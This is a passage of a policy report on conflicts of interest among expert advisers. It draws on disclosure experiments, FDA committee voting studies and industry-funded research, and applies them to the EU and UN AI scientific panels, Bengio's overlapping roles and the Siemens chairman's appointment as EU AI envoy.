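| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

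Advisers' advice was $3.32 above their own private estimates when their conflict was undisclosed and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Disclosure raised the advice by nearly $4, but the estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more. The estimators' errors were 30% larger with disclosure than without it.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up less accurate. The fall in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

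A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses near the university, which advisers could estimate fairly well. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which usually brought them closer to the right price. But disclosure still affected earnings much as it had with the jars.

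### Why a warning can backfire

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice inflates it to compensate. If a company's economist thinks officials will halve her estimate of what a rule would cost, she has a reason to double it. The other is moral licence. An adviser may feel guilty about misleading someone who trusts her, but less so once that person has been warned.

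Listeners correct too little partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions on subjects such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

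Later experiments have produced mixed results. In some, feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure, Cain and Banker report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). They doubt that the favourable results apply to real advice, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is reasonable, since experts often give biased advice without realising it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation and competition to the coin-jar experiment. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make biased advice worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

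Unlike the students, officials who receive an AI panel's advice can ask an expert for her calculations, compare her answer with her colleagues' and remember who misled them last time. They lose much of this advantage when the only evidence is a developer's unpublished test results, because they can then check the advice little better than the students, who saw the jar for only ten seconds.

All these experiments test disclosure as a warning to the person who receives the advice. On an expert panel, officials can also use a declaration of interests to take a member off a task, so that nobody has to work out how far to discount her advice. The experiments are therefore a strong argument against treating declarations as a substitute for recusal, but only a weak argument against declarations themselves.

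### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside scientists whether it should approve new drugs. It followed their advice in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. An official reads out the members' financial ties at the start of each meeting, and the transcripts record how each member votes, so researchers can compare members' ties with their votes.

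*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA meetings held between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure practices. At least one voting member declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but recusals made up only about 1% of members' appearances. In January 2002 the FDA began asking for more detail about ties at meetings on specific products. Members almost always gave the new details, such as the value of a consulting contract, but the rates of conflict and recusal barely changed.

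Lurie and colleagues studied 76 meetings where members voted yes or no on a particular drug, to see whether ties affected votes. Members with any tie to the industry were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one. The increase was 20% for members with ties to the drugmaker's competitors, even though one might expect them to vote against it. The researchers found no clear effect for ties to the drugmaker itself, but they had only 11 usable meetings for that comparison.

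The FDA took this as evidence that members vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may indicate sympathy for the industry in general. If they are right, committees that included many of these members would be more likely to approve drugs, even though the members did not favour a particular company.

The FDA then paid consultants to repeat the work on a larger sample. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings up to early 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices. Members with any tie were 7% more likely to vote for the product, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, members with ties to competitors again favoured the product, casting 95 votes for it when the consultants had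 expected about 82. The consultants found no evidence that members tended to vote in their own financial interests.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

Both studies grouped members who worked only for the drugmaker with those who also worked for its competitors. Pham-Kanter (2014) separated the two groups in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*. She compared each group with members who had no ties, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings over 15 years.

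She reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that 60% of members without ties vote for the drug.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60% |
| Drugmaker and competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 64% |
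| Drugmaker only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the drugmaker only | 4.97 | 88% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who owned shares only in the drugmaker, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favour. But members who took speaking fees or similar honoraria from both the drugmaker and its competitors were less likely to support the drug than members without ties.

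An expert with several clients may depend less on each one, and rival companies' interests may partly cancel out. But companies choose their advisers and naturally invite scientists who already think well of their drugs. The very high figure for advisory boards could reflect opinions that members held before they received any money. Pham-Kanter's data cannot separate this explanation from the influence of payment, though an official choosing a neutral panel has reason to be wary of advisory board members either way.

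This finding applies to only some of an AI panel's work. If the panel is judging whether one developer's model is dangerous, an expert with grants from that developer and two of its competitors may well be more neutral than one who depends on that developer alone. But if the panel is advising on a rule that would cost every large developer money, all three grants give the expert a reason to oppose it. An AI panel should therefore not treat ties to several companies as harmless unless the companies have opposing interests in the question.

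### Whether exclusion would have changed the result

A small bias among a few members rarely decides a vote. Suppose a committee of 13 is voting on a drug, and two members with ties only to the drug's maker are each 69% likely to support it instead of 60%. On average, their bias adds a total of about a fifth of a vote in the drug's favor.

The committee studies fit this arithmetic. When Lurie and colleagues removed the votes of everyone with a tie, support for the drug fell at 31 meetings and rose at eight, but no result changed. In the FDA's larger sample, removing these votes changed seven of 139 results. In six of the seven, the vote was evenly split before or after the removal. The seventh was a 9–6 vote in 2007 in favour of giving the flu vaccine FluMist to certain young children, which would have become a vote against. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter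 Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes another analysis with a similar conclusion.

The best-known counterexample, which falls outside these samples, is a 2005 committee meeting on the heart risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Lurie and colleagues note that without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs from the market. One meeting is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it shows that the average can hide a serious exception.

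Recounting a vote without the members who had ties also understates their influence, because they may have persuaded colleagues with no ties before the vote. Nobody knows how their replacements would have voted. The studies also leave out people the FDA had already barred because their conflicts were too serious, so they cannot show how much bias that screening prevented.

The EU Scientific Panel's closest equivalent to a drug committee's vote is an alert about a dangerous model, which needs the support of 31 of the 60 members. A few biased votes would seldom decide one. Most of the panel's work is advice on matters such as tests and thresholds, and a lead author can shape that advice by choosing which evidence to include. Drug committees have no good measure of this kind of influence, but it gives officials a reason to be stricter about who drafts the advice than about who votes on it.

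Companies can also fund meeting participants whom the rules for scientists do not cover. Lurie and colleagues found 44 statements in which patient groups mentioned an organisational tie, and in 32 the group acknowledged funding from a company the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to such ties than to those of its scientists. AI bodies that consult charities could ask each one whether a developer funds it.

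### Who pays for the research

A panel free of conflicts can still give biased advice if it relies on biased studies. In medicine, the link between funding and results is well established. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes how the Cochrane Collaboration, which specialises in combining medical evidence, reviewed 48 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to find that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

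The size of industry funding's effect varies a lot. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that an analysis of nutrition research found that studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach a favourable conclusion than an unfavourable one, compared with studies that had no industry money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, and the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. It includes no independent trials in that comparison, so it cannot show the full effect of industry money.

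Some studies find no effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examines 67 trials of ingredients such as probiotics in infant formula. Conclusions were positive in 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials and in seven of the 11 that clearly had other funding. The difference was not statistically significant, but 11 trials are too few to rule out a real difference.

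A company can get favourable results without cheating. It may test a drug only when it has good reason to expect success, or compare it with a weak alternative. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that companies can fund scientists whose approach already suits them. Those scientists then publish more and rise to senior posts, so the field shifts towards the company's preferred questions even if every study is honest. Google, Facebook and Twitter, for instance, supported misinformation research on labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing false posts.

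Readers need to know what a study's funder did, as well as who it was. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined a sample of 192 trials that compared statins with other drugs. Of the 95 that disclosed industry funding, only 20 explained the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped prepare the article, among other things. An AI panel should ask who designed a test and who could stop its publication, as well as who paid for it.

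The comparable work on AI measures influence, not bias. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers have a growing citation impact, mostly cite other industry-funded papers, and cite newer work than other papers do. A panel that gathers evidence by following references from the most cited papers will therefore tend to find more industry-funded work. This could narrow the questions the panel considers, but these citation patterns do not show that the papers' findings favour the companies.

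Measuring bias in AI research would be harder than in medicine, where many teams test the same drug and reviewers can compare their results. In AI, the developer may be the only one able to run some tests on its model. For a fair comparison, the developer, a tester it pays and an independent laboratory would need to run the same safety test on the same model. The AI Office could arrange this as part of its evaluations.

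### What strict exclusion costs

The main argument against strict exclusion is that regulators and companies want the same experts. McComas and colleagues (2005) call this the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists*. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 FDA committee that considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

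Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) tried to measure this loss of expertise in another study for the FDA, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*. They scored 124 committee members on their years of experience, number of publications and how often other researchers cited them. Members who had needed a waiver scored 0.40 on average, and the rest scored 0.31. One expert who scored 0.42 had 296 publications, while another with the same number of years in the field scored 0.32 and had 140. Members who had needed waivers were more expert on average by this measure, but a scientist with 140 publications is still qualified.

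The consultants then looked for people who could replace 17 members who had waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, whose average score of 0.54 was higher than that of the members they would replace. Many of the 70 probably had conflicts too, and the consultants did not ask whether any of them would serve. They judged that a panel without conflicts might be impossible and would certainly cost more to recruit. Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and concluded instead that the agency could easily find enough qualified people without conflicts, FDAnews reported in *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

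The groups' "easily" is too strong, because nobody had contacted the candidates. But the FDA had not looked very hard. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that officials considered word of mouth their best way to recruit, which limited how many names they received. GAO suggested approaching more retired experts, university staff and statisticians. Former members also mentioned deterrents that had little to do with exclusion, including the time involved, the financial forms and bad publicity. Some committees could clearly manage with few conflicts, since Lurie and colleagues had found that seven of 16 kept their conflict rates at or below 20%.

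Whether conflict-of-interest rules leave seats empty is also disputed. A 2007 law limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reported that vacancy rates had reached 24% that year and that the change might make seats easier to fill. Public Citizen disagreed in its newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, pointing out that the FDA had granted fewer waivers than the law allowed. The FDA's commissioner had blamed the rules for the vacancies but later withdrew her claim. The limit on waivers therefore probably did not cause the vacancies directly, although the prospect of screening may have put some people off applying.

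The EU Scientific Panel had hundreds of applicants, but it risks having plenty of good academics and nobody who knows how a developer trains or tests its newest models. The FDA consultants' score would not reveal this gap because it rewards long careers and many publications, and some of the people who know most about advanced models are young and cannot publish their work. Hearings with developers' engineers would fill part of the gap. The panel's secretariat could also record each time recusal removes a specialist from a task and whether it found a replacement. These records would give the next revision of the rules better evidence than the FDA had.

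## Interests and independence on the UN scientific panel

The UN AI Panel needs independence from more parties than the EU Scientific Panel does. Its reports cover products made by companies that employ some of its members. It relies on donations, and the governments it advises appointed its members and can end its mandate. Protecting the panel from one of these groups can make it more dependent on another. For example, if it turned down private money, it would need more from governments.

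### How the General Assembly appointed the members

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to publish an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to choose them for their expertise in AI and related fields, balance the list by gender and geography, and give "due consideration" to people governments nominated. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

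More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during the five-week call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members for a term from February 2026 to February 2029. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from Paraguay and the United States. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it was concerned that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly appears to have voted on the list as a whole, which would have left Ukraine no way to vote against that expert alone.

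The limits on nationality and affiliation are weaker than they seem. The resolution does not cap the number of members from industry, so twenty companies could fill all 40 seats with two employees each without breaking the affiliation rule. The nationality rule allows only two Americans, but six members of other nationalities are professors at universities in the United States, including the Latvian and Senegalese members, who both work at Princeton.

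When nominated, candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not list disqualifying interests, set out a procedure for recusal, or require anyone to show the disclosures to the Assembly or the public. It therefore leaves even more to officials' discretion than the EU Scientific Panel's rules do.

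### Company employees as independent experts

The EU bars employees of AI providers from its Scientific Panel, but the UN does not bar them from its own. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models, and also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

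Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. He doubts that they can protect it, because four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

The UN AI Panel has a reason to include company scientists. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot demand information from developers, so it depends more on people who already have that information. But company scientists could answer the panel's questions as witnesses and leave the writing to others. Barral serves "in a personal capacity", which means that she does not speak for Google, although Google still pays her.

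The panel's first report shows why independence matters. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) begins its examples of AI's benefits with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. In a passage on open-source AI, the report calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" and lists Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, citing an announcement by the developer for GigaChat.

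None of this looks like favouritism, since almost any panel would have mentioned AlphaFold, and the report repeatedly warns that a few companies control the most advanced AI, which employees trying to please those companies would be unlikely to write. But the passage on open-source models discusses the danger of releasing models that cannot be recalled, and Meta has a direct interest in what governments conclude about that. Readers cannot tell whether Nickel drafted the passage, commented on it or recused himself. The report could answer this in a few lines by naming each chapter's lead authors and anyone who stepped aside.

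### Donors and the secretariat

The General Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources", so the panel needed outside money from the start. The resolution encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to give it, provided the contributions are public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for an assessment of its own products.

So far, the donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The United Nations says the panel could not have done its work without their "financial and in-kind contributions", but does not disclose the amounts or any conditions. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, so some of its contribution may have been in kind.

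The amounts matter because they show how easily a donor could stop the work. Suppose the panel's budget is €2 million. If each of the four donors gives €500,000, the panel can survive losing one. If one gives €1.7 million, the panel has a strong reason to keep that donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything. The current list doesn't show whether the funding is spread evenly or comes mostly from one donor.

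The panel also depends on the UN itself through its secretariat. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates and donations, and that governments wanted the secretariat to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI rather than be run solely by the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat under Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, with staff from other UN agencies.

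The UN has taken some precautions to protect the panel's independence. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval. The three people who helped edit and draft the report answer to the panel for its content and to the United Nations University only for administration. The description of this arrangement does not mention the nine rapporteurs, who come from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

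The report also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. That may be a good idea, but the UN would gain from it, and the panel's mandate is to avoid prescribing policy. A panel supported by UN staff should either leave such proposals to others or set out the alternatives in equal detail.

### The critique from Umeå

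A week after the report appeared, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence, though they did not accuse anyone of capture. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the report names donors without giving amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of interests by individual members, and that the panel in effect asks the public to trust it because its members are scientists.

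They also think the report hides disagreement. The panel's task includes documenting where scientists disagree, but it describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so readers cannot tell whether 39 members support a particular finding or 25. The charge is somewhat overstated, because the report lists seven areas in which the evidence does not allow confident conclusions. For example, it attributes differences between economic forecasts to economists' assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and what new work will appear. But the report gives little idea of how much the panel's members disagree with one another, which is different from uncertainty in the research.

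The sentence about endorsement appeared in the same words in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members included Virginia Dignum, one of the critics. Such wording lets a large group publish quickly, which was useful to the panel's 40 members, who had three months, one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. But the panel has a three-year term, which gives it time to do better.

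Another objection, made by Tucker and colleagues, is that the report gives more attention to advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, does stress catastrophic risk. In the United Nations press release for the report, he warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Nobody suggests that these members profit from the emphasis, so the question is one of balance between opinions. It would help if the panel explained how it ranked its subjects.

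The critics rightly point out that the report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models and then uses evidence from developers and people close to them. But one of their examples, the estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, probably comes from METR, an outside evaluator.

They propose five remedies:

1. Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including what counts as consensus.
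2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence people submit and the panel's replies to expert comments.
3. Set out competing scientific views and state how confident the panel is in each conclusion.
4. Publish members' declarations and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.
5. Pool the donations so that no government pays for a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

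The panel could adopt the first three itself, while Tucker and colleagues assign the other two to governments and the UN Secretariat. The committee in the fourth is probably the most valuable, because it could remove a member from a chapter instead of leaving readers to discount her advice. The second may make a member who works for a company less willing to criticise it, because her employer could read what she said. Summaries that report the arguments without names would avoid most of this problem.

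The critics disclose their own main ties. Dignum's advisory body recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, though they don't give the amounts either. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, notes that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Dignum and Jason Tucker had also advised the UN on the panel's design, in Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*. They may therefore be defending a design they had wanted from the beginning, but anyone can confirm from the report that the amounts are missing.

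### What the UN has acknowledged

In September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's links with investors in AI. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline attributes the word "conflicts" to the UN, which does not appear to have published a statement. The word alone does not show which members the UN meant, or whether it had already dealt with their conflicts.

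Acknowledging a conflict of interest does not mean admitting misconduct, and a tie to a developer through a donor is usually weaker than a salary from one. How much such a tie matters depends partly on whether the donor still has a stake in the company and how easily the member could replace the money. Only a detailed declaration can show these facts.

The UN may have done more to manage conflicts of interest than it has shown publicly. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) reports that it assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal. He presents the panel as an example of good practice, while Tucker and colleagues at Umeå consider its independence unproven. Both can be right, because Kahl is judging the screening itself and Tucker and colleagues are judging what outsiders can check.

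On 21 September 2026, the UN's page about the panel's members had short biographies but no declarations of interest. The UN does not appear to have published declarations or a written conflict policy for the panel since then. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does not publish its authors' forms either, but a standing committee reviews them, so outsiders at least know who is responsible. The UN could match this by naming the people who check the panel's declarations and publishing the precautions they agreed on, while keeping members' finances private.

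### One scientist in several posts

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also sits on the EU Scientific Panel. He chaired the International AI Safety Report from its beginning. The British government commissioned the report, a review of research on advanced AI, after hosting a summit in 2023. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal.

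The Safety Report handles independence differently from the UN AI Panel. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the chair ultimate responsibility and the final decision. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises him, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), and the report can record dissenting views that remain after discussion. Governments may send anyone they like, and the UK government listed a Sony Group executive as Japan's adviser. An adviser with a commercial interest does less harm in this arrangement because advisers cannot control the text, but the result depends heavily on the chair.

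British officials reviewed some of Bengio's roles separately. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute he founded. It said that the Safety Report needed staff who answered to its chair and that Mila could employ them. Officials assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required officials only to confirm that the assessment existed.

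In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The grant, of up to £697,756 over 21 months, goes to LawZero. The government told the House of Lords in autumn 2026 that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants.

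That reply removes the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped award money to his own organisation, but leaves open whether the board influenced what the fund would pay for. The government published the first call for proposals on the same day that it announced the board, so members could have shaped that call only if the government had consulted them beforehand. The question also covered which interests members had declared and who had stepped aside, but the published answer did not address this.

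Kahl argues that each institution can follow its own rules without anyone examining how an expert's roles affect one another. He makes no accusation against Bengio. He suggests that each institution consider an expert's other roles when they are relevant to the work it assigns, rather than assume that someone else has. He does not want a global supervisor of experts, which would be impractical.

The main risk for the UN AI Panel is that policymakers will mistake one body of work for several. The panel's preliminary report lists Safety Report publications at least three times in its references, and cites them for the claims that AI capabilities are still advancing and that current governance tools are insufficient. It would be strange for the panel to ignore such a large review, but an official who reads the same conclusion in both reports may count two independent judgements, even though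 the same scientist led both and the panel's report relied on the Safety Report. The official may count a third if the EU Scientific Panel then reaches a similar view.

Other people also link the two reports. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN AI Panel, was India's adviser on the Safety Report. Mila announced that several members of its community had contributed to the UN report, but the report's list of supporting staff does not mention the institute. These links are unsurprising in a small field, and experience with one report probably improves the next.

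As a precaution, it would be sensible to treat the Safety Report as the European Food Safety Authority treats an expert's own study. Bengio could co-chair the panel and explain the earlier findings, while another member led any discussion of how much weight those findings deserve. The panel could also mark the conclusions that rest mainly on the Safety Report, so that readers would know whether the UN had rechecked a claim or only repeated it.

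### Governments and the final wording

At a press conference published by the United Nations, Guterres said he wants the panel to be a body that "doesn't serve the interests of any country". Members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. According to Oweke, countries disagreed during the negotiations about the panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and to offer some guidance on how the panel was run. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it.

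The negotiators could not agree on the panel's rules of procedure, so they left them out of the resolution. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules, including any on conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules. The UN's arrangement limits governments' influence, but it lets the panel's leaders write the rules that cover their own conflicts of interest, so somebody outside the panel should at least review the draft.

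The IPCC gives governments much more control. They help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. This exposes the most widely read part of the report to political pressure, because a government that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others agree to soften it. But governments also find it harder to dismiss a summary that their own delegates approved. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A summary of AI research would be useless if it took that long to produce.

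Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments filter the UN AI Panel's reports in a similar way. The resolution does not include such a step, and the panel says it had full discretion over the contents of its first report. Governments can comment when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, which happens up to twice a year, but they do not vote on the text.

A proposal from the University of Oxford tried to combine the two approaches. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a committee of 15 to 20 experts who would write the annual report. The committee would exclude anyone who worked for a company or a government, or earned significant consulting fees from one, though former employees would be eligible. Four working groups would supply the detailed research, and each could include up to three people with ties to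 industry. Companies and campaigners would advise through separate councils.

An elected council of 40 governments would then review the report. Any member could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. This is a good answer to the IPCC's problem, because a single government could object publicly without delaying the others. The experts would also have to include all credible positions on a question, which would address the complaint that reports understate disagreement.

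The weak point is the final approval, which also needs a two-thirds majority. Fourteen governments could not rewrite a sentence themselves, but they could refuse to approve the whole report unless the experts made the changes they wanted. Letting the experts publish without approval after a fixed period, with the governments' objections attached, would remove this threat.

| Body | Governments' part in the text | Who has the last word | Time between full reports |
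|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Comments only | The panel's members | One year |
| IPCC | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Governments on the summary, scientists on the full assessment | Six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | Advice from government nominees | The chair | About one year |
| Oxford proposal | Footnotes, amendments and final approval | Two-thirds of a 40-government council | One year |

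The General Assembly chose the arrangement that gives governments the least control over the wording of the panel's reports, and it did not adopt the Oxford proposal's ban on company employees. Governments can still apply pressure in other ways. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, well before the members' term ends, and three governments already supply much of the panel's known support. If the panel expects a vote on whether it continues, it may avoid findings that would anger a large group of countries, even though none of them can edit its reports. The Assembly could reduce this risk by publishing its review criteria in advance and guaranteeing the panel's funding until February 2029, whatever its reports conclude.

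## Advisers and officials who keep outside posts

A panel of 60 can leave one member off a task, but a government with a single AI adviser usually has no substitute. It also tends to want someone with long business experience, who may not give up a career for a one-year post. The appointing official therefore has to decide which outside interests the adviser can keep and what work she must avoid as a result.

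### Five tools and their gaps

| Tool | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a board role | Attending the company's meetings while in the public post | Shares, friendships and the prospect of returning |
| Selling holdings | Profiting from later rises in the share price | Loyalty to old colleagues; holdings that belong to a fund or a relative |
| Recusal by subject | Working on a named company or topic | General rules that affect the company along with many others |
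| Waiver | Nothing, though a published one tells outsiders about the interest | The interest itself, which the adviser keeps |
| Cooling-off period after leaving | Moving straight to a company the adviser dealt with | Advisers who never left the company; rewards that arrive later |

Selling a conflicting interest is usually the most reliable of these remedies because nobody has to police it afterwards. Recusal depends on the adviser noticing each time a subject involves her interests, and on colleagues not asking for her opinion informally.

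A cooling-off period reduces the value of an official's inside information more than the value of her contacts. Her knowledge of an unreleased model may be of little use a year later, but her former colleagues will still answer her calls.

### The Siemens chairman as EU envoy

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its first Special Envoy for Industrial AI. He advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Snabe used to run the software company SAP and now chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering group. The board appoints and oversees the company's managers, and German law requires its members to act in the company's interest.

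Jim Hagemann Snabe's post as the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI is unpaid and lasts until 31 March 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He will write a report on industrial AI with recommendations. The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest before appointing him, and that its own staff did not have the same breadth of experience. For his term, Snabe suspended his membership of Google Cloud's advisory board and of the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, but he remained chairman of Siemens.

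*Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks before the appointment. Kim van Sparrentak, who led the Greens' work on those rules in the European Parliament, complained that a company which had fought them would now help decide how Europe used AI.

A week after the appointment, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke it. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), puts Siemens' yearly spending on EU lobbying at at least €3.5 million. The groups add, citing US financial filings, that Snabe still owned C3.ai shares worth over $4 million. He sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and owned its securities. He was also a director of Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent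 and Alibaba. The Commission's announcement mentioned neither Bloom Energy nor Temasek.

Snabe's C3.ai shares show how little a suspension can achieve by itself. If the share price rises by 10%, he gains about $400,000 whether or not he attends board meetings. He could have removed that interest by selling the shares before he started.

*Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament raised similar concerns. They asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests, the selection procedure and the full conflict assessment. They also asked which subjects he would step aside from. They argued that one large company's interests are not the same as those of start-ups, workers and consumers.

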